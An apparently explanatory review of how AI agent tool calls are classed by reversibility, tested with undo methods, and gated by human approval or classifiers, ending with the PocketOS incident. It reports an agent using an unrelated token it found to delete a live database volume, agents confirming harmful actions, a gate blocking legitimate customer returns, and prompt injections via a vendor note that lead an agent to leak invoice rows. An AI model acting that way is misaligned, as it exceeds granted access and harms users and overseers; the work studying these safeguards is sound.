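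| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Run automatically |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Run, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
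| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never on the agent's decision alone |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An audit log that contains every old value meets only the first condition. R3 also covers all changes to access rights, passwords and service availability.

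A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call that the program does not recognize is R4. Rules can give a tool a lower class for particular inputs, but those inputs should match a narrowly described safe form. Checking only that a database query begins with `SELECT`, the command for reading, is too broad, because the query may still call a function that writes.

If a tool has no record but its server is trusted, the program assigns a class from the tool's MCP hints. Read-only tools get R0. Of the rest, tools that deal with outside systems get R4, other destructive tools get R3, and the remainder get R1. A tool without hints gets R4 because the protocol's defaults classify it as changing things in the outside world.

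The released program differs from the suggested policy. It asks for approval of R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the host's existing rules, so a call classed as harmless may still trigger a prompt.

A company can lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first. It has to declare what it will save, how it will restore that state and how long it will keep the copy. The call keeps its original class unless the program receives confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs. The program does not make the copy or check that it is complete. If the company saved the 412 accounts but forgot the invoices, the confirmation would be accurate and the invoices would still be lost.

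*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) gives some evidence for saving the state beforehand. The researchers changed an agent's prompt and then tried to restore its old behavior. Reinstalling a saved copy of the prompt restored it, to within a margin of one task in 20. When a program wrote an undo without seeing the old prompt, the old behavior did not return. They tried only three such undos, all similar.

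A promised undo can also expire. According to miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, Gmail allows 30 seconds to cancel a message and Google Calendar keeps deleted events for 30 days. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for such time limits, but their experiments did not test any.

### A registry of draft labels

The 536 labeled tools come from 20 MCP servers. The registry puts 333 of them (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. An AI system helped draft and audit the labels, and all of them still have draft status.

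Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with the classes that the program would derive from the tools' own hints. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare (24.5%). The hints led to a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. The 118 include all 13 comparable tools labelled R2, because no combination of hints leads to R2.

About half of the differences do not affect approval. For instance, the program asks for approval whether a tool is R3 or R4. For 61 tools, the difference changes whether the program asks. Using the hints would add a prompt for 41 tools that the registry rates as safe enough to run without one, and would skip the prompt for 20 tools where the registry requires it. Servers label 10 of those 20 as read-only, while the registry lists them as irreversible.

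The 24.5% comes from comparing two sets of claims. Nobody ran the 118 tools to find out which claims were right, so it is not an error rate for either side.

In a second comparison, Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, rating 148 tools and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools (50.7%) and were higher for 67 and lower for 6. Agreement varied widely by class.

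| Registry's class | Tools rated | Same rating | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The agreement rate also isn't an error rate, because two ratings can agree and both be wrong. Sufi, a coauthor of the study, made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because it classed a browser tool as R0 even though the tool has an option that writes a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, where most ratings differed, but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the registry, the agreement would be about 74%.

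The R1 row is still a concern because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking, and the reviewer accepted that label for 1 tool in 31. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the ratings differed partly over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. The written rules allow such differences. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is always R4, but a change that only triggers a notification keeps the class of that change. A reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure will therefore choose higher classes.

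*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, restricts how easy to undo a tool can be labeled. Each kind of effect, such as writing files or running shell commands, has a limit on how far it can be undone, and a tool gets the limit of whichever of its effects is hardest to undo. A tool can be labeled harder to undo than its limit, but if any tool is labeled easier to undo, the whole system won't start. This keeps a tool's label from contradicting its list of effects, but the label can still be wrong if the list or the limits are wrong.

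### Undoing a change after someone else has worked

In the file tests, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague then edited the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The first restored the saved copy of the whole file. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, a check they call a guard. The third used a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed.

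| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original file restored | Original file restored | Original file restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

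Each result was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. When the copy was unavailable in a further test, the program withheld the agent's edit, as the capture rule requires.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test of the same problem in the software around an agent. The test required removing an earlier change while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 attempts, which is unsurprising because a snapshot from before both changes doesn't include the later one.

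Waghmare and Sufi called real MCP tools for Git and the database program SQLite on small test projects. The table shows some of the 16 situations they tested, each with two texts. A complete repeat of the tests gave identical results.

| Change | Undo | Is the earlier state back? | Is later work by others safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Soft reset | Yes | There was none |
| Git commit during a merge | Soft reset | No, the merge markers are gone | There was none |
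| Git commit, followed by a colleague's commit | Soft reset | No | No |
| New SQLite table | Delete the table | Yes | There was none |
| New table with automatic numbering | Delete the table | No, an empty internal table remains | There was none |
| New table, to which someone then adds a row | Delete the table | Yes | No |
| New value in a row | Roll back after the call | No, the change is already final | There was none |
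| New value in a row, followed by someone's change to another row | Put the saved value back | For that row | Yes |

A *soft reset* moves a Git branch back by one commit without changing the files on disk. While a merge is pending, Git keeps markers of which branch is being merged in. The soft reset restored the files and the branch but not these markers, so if the user commits again, Git will not record that the two branches were joined. The registry classifies Git commits as R1 without mentioning this exception.

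The soft reset also failed when a colleague's commit came after the agent's. It removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's mistake in place, because it always removes the latest commit. A guard that checked which commit was the latest prevented this by blocking the reset.

If an agent creates a table and someone else then adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its state before the agent acted. A test that only compares the database before the action and after the undo would count this as a success, even though the other person's row is lost. A test therefore has to check separately that the unwanted change is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

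An undo can protect later work by checking the current value in the same command that changes it. Suppose an agent wrongly closed account 1007, which had been active:

```
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'active'
WHERE id = 1007 AND status = 'closed';
```

If an employee has since set the status to "under review", the condition fails and the command changes nothing. In both kinds of test, Waghmare and Sufi's conditional updates restored the old value if nobody had changed that row and otherwise left the row unchanged. The tests ran one change at a time, so they don't show what happens if someone edits the row or file while an undo is in progress.

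All these recovery methods belong to the experiment. The classification program itself supplies no merge, guard or conditional update.

### Recovering text from a closed browser tab

An agent that closes a tab may destroy something its user was writing. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs, and tried to get the text back, either with the browser's command for reopening a closed tab or by visiting the page's address again.

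| How the page stores the draft | Reopen the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab in Safari | Visit the address again in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not stored | Full text | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, stored for this tab only | Full text | Empty | Empty |
| Plain text box, stored on the computer after every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, stored on the computer after the first edit only | Full text | First edit only | First edit only |
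| Formatted-text editor, not stored | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Restarting the browser was riskier than closing a tab. In Chromium and Firefox, the full text survived a restart only if the page had stored it on the computer after every edit.

The difference between the browsers may come from how they were tested, since Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari through its ordinary interface but ran the other two through automation software without a visible window. They also tested only two drafts per condition and didn't count how many real websites store drafts in each way.

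But the results still show why one label for "close tab" cannot be right everywhere. The registry classes closing the browser as R3, and the reviewer chose R4. Both may be too cautious for a page that stores every edit. To declare the action restorable, the host would need information about how the open page stores text, and would need to have tested the recovery in the user's browser.

### What the labels would have held up

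To find out how the classes would affect approvals, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The runs came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in the data that some of its agents read, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. Of the runs, 1,209 contained no hostile instructions. The other 949 did, and the attack achieved its goal in 47 of them. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these 47 attacks to a particular action.

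One test compared a *session guard*, which considers what the agent has already done, with a simple rule that separates reading from writing and with a rule that covers only severe actions. Under the session guard, once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out becomes R4 unless the company has approved the destination.

| Rule | Harmful actions that would need approval, of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
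|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

All of the guard's advantage over the read/write rule comes from how it treats web pages. Opening a page looks like reading, but it also sends the page's address to whoever runs the website, and an agent following hostile instructions could put a customer's details in that address. The guard therefore treats opening a page as a possible disclosure. Without this assumption, the guard catches 18 of the 29 harmful actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

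The guard produced only 9 more approval requests than the read/write rule, an increase of 0.5%. That figure includes 1,112 ordinary runs that simulate customer service, where the two rules produced requests equally often. All 11 additional harmful actions came from tasks in an imitation of Slack, the workplace chat service. In the 21 ordinary runs of those tasks, approval requests rose from 34 to 47, or by 38%. A company whose agents often browse the web can expect an increase closer to 38% unless it has a list of approved websites, which the replay lacked.

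Saving copies of files in advance did little to reduce interruptions. It removed one of the 1,904 requests in ordinary runs, and 14 in runs with hostile instructions.

The 29 out of 29 result shows only that the guard would have requested approval. Nobody approved or refused anything, and the replay kept counting calls after the point where a refusal would have changed what the agent did next. Waghmare and Sufi also had to assign classes to 106 benchmark functions themselves, so the replay doesn't test the 536 registry labels. They have not tested the system with working agents and real approvers.

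### Refusing calls that have no listed way back

*POLAR* blocks an agent's call when it finds no adequate way to undo it. For each area of work, a person writes down which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and which effects are permanent. Before a call runs, the program searches these relations for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and checks any conditions against the recorded state. Each sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the call if no sequence scores at least 0.80.

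Suppose changing a flight back has a weight of 0.9 and the fee counts as a 10% loss. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the call goes ahead. With a 15% loss, the score would be 0.765 and the program would block the call.

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench with six models in three areas of customer service. They attempted 150 runs for each combination. The table gives mean task scores out of 100, first without the gate and then with it.

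| Agent's model | Airline | Retail | Telephone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 / 46.2 | 21.3 / 11.3 | 3.0 / 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 / 47.3 | 4.7 / 7.6 | 0.9 / 6.2 |
| Nemotron 9B | 27.7 / 38.7 | 16.8 / 13.5 | 13.3 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.0 / 47.8 | 10.1 / 7.6 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.7 / 45.3 | 45.5 / 21.3 | 9.3 / 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.0 / 54.1 | 38.3 / 17.3 | 32.7 / 26.7 |

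Scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The gate helped the four weaker models on airline tasks but hurt the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, it cut both stronger models' scores by more than half.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo changes. In a separate set of runs with Qwen3-8B, the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline relations contain none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet the score still rose by 8.7 points, compared with 8.0 with the full set of relations. Blocking every change helps whenever the right outcome is to change nothing, for example because the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants.

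The blocked calls may explain why retail did badly. The gate blocked 1,745 calls across all the runs. For 910 of them, the search found no acceptable way to undo the call, and 833 had a listed effect on the outside world. These 833 included many returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may legitimately ask for. The researchers did not label the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so nobody knows how many of the refusals were right.

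The gate also never runs the undo it finds. It only confirms that someone has listed one, and the list could be wrong.

### Rolling back repairs that fail

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses undo while agents repair a cloud system. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, and an undo program reverses fixes that fail. Every change must have an undo, so the system rejects destructive commands or replaces them with recoverable ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records the state of each resource before changing it, and undoes changes by restoring those states in reverse order.

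To decide whether to keep a fix, the system calculates the severity of the fault from three counts: alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines. In state *s*, the severity is

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken guarantees + w₃ × failed machines

where the weights *w* are positive. After a fix of at most 20 commands, the system keeps the result if μ(after) ≤ μ(before) and otherwise restores the earlier state. It follows that the severity after any completed attempt is never higher than it was at the start. This holds only if the undo works exactly, which Chen and colleagues assume in their proof. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice when a change affects an application's own data or outside services.

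The guarantee doesn't apply during an attempt. In one example, the agent shuts down a service to upgrade it, and the severity rises from 15 to 22 before falling to 11. The other agents never observe the 22, but the service's users might.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated cloud faults. They also tested a version without undo, in which each new attempt started from the state the previous one left, and a version allowed only one attempt.

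| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 faults | ITBench, 18 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 69.2% repaired | 50.0% repaired |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of repaired faults from 3 to 9. On ITBench, it made no difference. The agent could clear 8 of the 18 faults there just by restarting the failing programs, because the simulated faults did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as broken hardware.

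These figures count repaired faults, so they're only indirect evidence that the undo restores the previous state. The benchmarks are also small. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, describes several other agents that companies use in production, but cites only benchmark results for this one.

The severity score can also miss damage. Suppose a repair clears an alert about a full disk by deleting old files, including the 9,000 invoices. No alert, service guarantee or machine depends on the invoices, so the severity falls and the system keeps the change without triggering the undo, even if the undo would work perfectly.

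## Studies of people who approve an agent's actions

When an action has no tested undo, many designs have a person approve it first. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined never show an approval prompt. If there is a prompt, the approver in the invented example sees something like "delete 412 accounts, restorable from backup" and clicks yes or no. A good approver refuses harmful requests and approves harmless ones.

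In an experiment, the researchers know which requests are harmful, so they can measure both. Usage data cover far more decisions, but usually nobody knows which approvals were mistakes.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant that wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. About half of the participants could edit the plan. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the plan ran, which made four groups. Everyone did the same six tasks, three with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

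Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues called this trust *calibrated* if a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table gives the range of calibrated trust across the four groups, then the share of correct outcomes with no human involvement and with both kinds of involvement.

| Task | Original plan | Calibrated trust | Correct outcome, no involvement | Correct outcome, both kinds |
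|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Someone who trusted every plan would be right only about the three correct ones, for an average of 50%. The two groups that could not edit the plans averaged 51% and 50%.

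The measure is a little too strict, because the credit card plan was flawed but the assistant still got the right outcome in 78% of runs without any help, so people who expected a correct outcome were usually right. The currency exchange is a clearer case. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the assistant, which performs one action per step, missed one. Without editing, the outcome was wrong every time, yet 80% to 89% of the people in those groups trusted the plan, even though a tutorial had explained the format beforehand.

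Editing also made some good plans worse. On the alarm task, 95% and 89% of outcomes were correct in the groups that could not edit, compared with 75% and 82% in the groups that could. Checking actions as they ran helped most on the trip task, where the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, but more than three-quarters of outcomes were still wrong. Across all six tasks, involving people made no reliable difference to the share of correct outcomes, and the people involved reported a heavier mental load and less confidence.

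Participants earned 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result, so they had much less to lose than someone exchanging 10,000 euros. The plans also described steps rather than effects.

Two smaller studies looked at people who follow an agent's work as it happens. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people found an average of 2.12 problems per session with an agent that showed its steps and 1.75 with an ordinary one, but their success rates were almost the same (53% and 50%). In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising an agent that operated a screen made people less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the screen, and often missing actions because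 the screen changed too fast.

### Changing what the approval screen shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the screen. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and sending the file is harmful only because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

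Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
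| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 points from the first screen to the third, while approvals of harmless ones fell by only about 4, so people were not just refusing more of everything.

The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. The fourth screen connected the steps with a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this lowered harmful approvals by another 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Where the harm depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

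Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary work than in the study. If 1 request in 100 were harmful and people behaved the same way, then for every 1,000 requests, replacing the first screen with the fourth would stop about 3 more harmful actions. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend several more hours reading.

All the information on the four screens was true, so the study can't show whether an approver would notice a false declaration, such as one that leaves out 9,000 invoices. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong summaries. Wrong summaries are a realistic risk, because the monitor the researchers built to supply the facts missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test.

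None of the four screens stated whether the action could be undone. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they consider reversibility when they grant permissions, and the study proposes that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This proposal still needs to be tested in an experiment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

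### What repeated prompts do

The classic study of how people respond to warnings, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), predates AI agents. It covered more than 25 million warnings in web browsers. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing, and a third of those about a site's security certificate. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the certificate warnings. People evidently do not dismiss every warning by reflex, and dismissing one is not always a mistake, since many certificate warnings come from a badly configured site rather than an attack.

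A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review these permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run, replaced one ordinary prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

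Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop fits habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a familiar prompt. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful.

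Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 points, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. The paper favors habituation as the explanation because reviewers also put less effort into their comments, although better code would also need fewer comments. Some people stop looking at prompts altogether. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The paper says some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

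### Replacing the person with a classifier

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model decides whether each risky call may run. Anthropic gave this classifier the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The table shows the published results and figures derived from them by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
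| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands but, as Willison pointed out, would have let the other 11% through. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same ones, and adding the testers' judgment would have stopped only 6 more commands.

Anthropic published less favorable numbers in March 2026. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a call. A quick first stage flags suspicious calls, and a slower second stage checks those again.

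| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempts allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

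Ambiguous requests may be even harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which auto mode allows inside a project without running the classifier.

Approvers that read only the command can also miss what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file in the project folder. Their system runs each command in an isolated container, gives a model a short report of the observed effects, and rolls the command back if the model objects. With their system, 6.7% of 682 tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems.

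Wu and colleagues also tested pairs of identical commands in which only one called a harmful tool. Approvers that saw only text blocked both commands. Showing them predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing them observed effects reduced both. Every approver was a model, so people might not benefit as much.

### Whether the agent asks at all

Some developers train the agent itself to stop and ask before a consequential step. OpenAI's system card for Operator (2025), an agent that used a web browser, reported that across 607 test tasks the agent asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure doesn't count unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent also asks before steps such as purchases.

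An agent may fail to ask even when it has the relevant information. *SEAM* (2026), an independent test of agents that operate a screen, put the fact that made an action harmful on a page the agent had to open. DeepSeek agents received that page before the decision in every run, yet they confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs. When the fact was in an email the agents did not have to open, they hardly ever opened it and took the harmful action in more than 90% of runs.

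Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stops on its own, and that it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval for an action, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Official guidance generally reserves human approval for the most important steps. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations define when a person must approve an agent's actions, including before irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions. It also warns that people may come to trust a system too much, and recommends regular checks on whether human oversight works. Those checks are important because an organization can meet the first recommendation with a prompt that everyone approves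 without reading.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in a March post that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in an August post that they approved 97%. Anthropic believes that many of them are clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they catch dangerous commands. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99%. A user who refuses 30 would approve 97%, whether those 30 include all of the dangerous commands or none of them.

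Other usage data support the company's interpretation but don't prove it. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything they are asked about. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Still, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, or turn prompts off because they are working in a sandbox.

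Users also approve more automatically as they gain experience. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. Monitoring may catch an irreversible step too late to prevent it.

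The company also estimated how often irreversible actions occur. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface, 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made both judgments from the context of each call, and some of the calls may have been simulations. Anthropic checked the ratings and found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The published averages don't show whether anyone reviewed the irreversible calls.

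Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one irreversible call.

Anthropic came closer to measuring the results of approval by having a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions could contain more harm even if they reviewed each action carefully.

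Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Their approvals are therefore poor evidence of what they want an agent to do. A host that used these approvals to decide which actions to allow automatically could keep allowing an action that someone had approved in a hurry.

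## What incidents and live operations show

Incidents show whether a statement about an action's effects or reversibility proved true when something depended on it. They are harder to reconstruct than experiments on approval, in which researchers plant the dangerous requests and know what each one would do. Most of what outsiders learn about an accident comes from the customer who lost data and the company that stored it, who may blame each other.

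### One call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on a *volume*, a kind of virtual disk, with the cloud provider Railway. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a long post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway a request with this instruction:

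```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups disappeared along with the data.

Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that this call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data." But nothing made the agent read the warning, and nobody checked the request against what PocketOS wanted. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, but the API had no such delay. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the API treated the agent's request like one from any automated script with a valid token.

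Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens restricted to one project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that the setup process did not make this option obvious. A token restricted to the test environment should have prevented this deletion, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

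The documentation page that contains the warning also lists an easy way to check the target, a read-only query for details of a volume in a particular environment. A host could require that query before every deletion and refuse the call if the volume belongs to the live system.

### Whether the data came back

Reports of the outcome differ mainly because people wrote them at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Source | State of the data |
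|---|---|---|
| April 25 | Crane's post | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway cannot say whether it can recover more |
| April 26 | A later post by Crane | Railway has recovered the data |
| April 28 | Railway's blog | The customer has "all their data" |
| April 29 | Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper | Railway restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane |

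The dates for the last three rows come from an ABC News article, Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full". The recovery is well established because the customer and Railway agree on it, even though the customer had been publicly furious with Railway the day before. However, the claim that no data was missing comes only from Railway.

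The warning that the deletion was permanent turned out to be wrong, at least for this customer. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the agent's call had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. He does not make clear which copy Railway used for PocketOS.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used the same call to delete the wrong volume and asked whether any internal snapshot existed (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee quoted the documentation and replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The reply did not mention offsite copies, so it gave the customer no reason to keep asking. It is unknown whether Railway could have recovered that volume too.

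The PocketOS deletion belongs in Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, hard to recover, because PocketOS could not restore the volume without Railway. The technical work was apparently quick. Most of the delay came before it, while Crane tried to find out whether recovery was possible. Getting the database back did not undo the disruption to rental companies, which in the meantime had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were. Crane spent the Saturday helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

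### What the provider changed

Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out volume deletions requested through its programming interface, as it already did for those made in the dashboard. It also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab also promised to reconsider how the company presents its tokens. The delay protects customers even when no one correctly predicts what a deletion will do, including when an agent is confident but wrong.

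The 48-hour window covers only some deletions. After the PocketOS recovery, another customer lost a database's contents to a command run inside the database and asked for the same help (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The reply marked as the solution said Railway could recover a deleted volume but could not undo a command run inside an intact one. The `delete_accounts` tool in the invented example works inside the database, so a company that hosted its accounts on Railway could not count on the window to bring back the 9,000 invoices. The customer thought Railway's blog post had implied broader protection than the company provides.

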